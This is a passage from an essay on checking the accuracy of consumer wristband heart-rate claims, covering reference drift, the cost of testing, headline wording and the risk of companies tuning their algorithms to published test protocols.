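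Comparing a new model only with the old one is a poor way to check its accuracy. If the old band read 3% above the ECG and the new one reads 3% above the old, the new band reads about 6% too high. After several generations the error could be large, even if each model closely matched the one before it.

A change to the heart rate variability algorithm also affects the recovery score and the advice. The company could run the old and new software on the same stored nights and count how often the recommended advice changes. If it changes on 1% of mornings, the original trial is still good evidence, but at 30% the company is effectively selling different advice. In that case, it should name the older version beside the figure or withdraw the claim until it has retested.

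### Cost, unread disclosures and teaching to the test

Small companies can't afford some of these tests. Filming 45 people for one waking day produces 450–630 hours of video, and two observers would each have to watch all of it. Johnston and colleagues therefore accept the laboratory and simulated-chore stages as a minimum. These take about 70 minutes per person, or roughly 53 hours for 45 people. A start-up that can afford to manufacture a wristband can afford that too. CTA's 2023 laboratory standard for heart rate is free to download.

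The training trial is much more expensive, and the amount of evidence US law requires depends partly on what it costs to get. But a small company can avoid that cost by not promising better training. The harder case is a start-up whose band does improve training but that can't afford to prove it, because a strict standard will delay its true claim.

Many consumers probably ignore qualifications, so the headline has to be accurate for someone who reads nothing else. "Within 3% of an ECG overnight, on average" includes the main limits in the claim itself. The company can also show a draft to a few hundred people and ask what they think the number means. Disclosures are still useful to reviewers, competitors and regulators, who can spot a mismatch between claim and evidence that most buyers would miss. Schoenmakers and colleagues found manufacturers' documentation imprecise even about basics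 such as sampling rates.

The most serious objection is that published thresholds invite tailoring. A company that knows the test consists of treadmill running, cycling and folding laundry can tune its algorithm to those activities. Developers can also overfit to stored recordings by trying 20 versions on the same 100 people and keeping the best. Companies can limit this by withholding some recordings from developers until the final test, and an outside laboratory can buy bands from a shop and add unannounced activities to the test. It is also harder to tune an algorithm to a day of ordinary life than to a treadmill run.

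Having no published threshold would be worse, because a company could then choose its statistic after seeing the results. In the 2021 test of CTA's standard, a Garmin watch passed one statistical test during chores, running, and mixed walking and jogging, because its average heart rate reading was close enough to the chest strap's. But its average percentage error in all three activities exceeded the researchers' 10% limit. They had decided beforehand that a device must pass every test, so they didn't count the watch as valid. A company that could choose its test afterwards could have reported only the one the watch passed.
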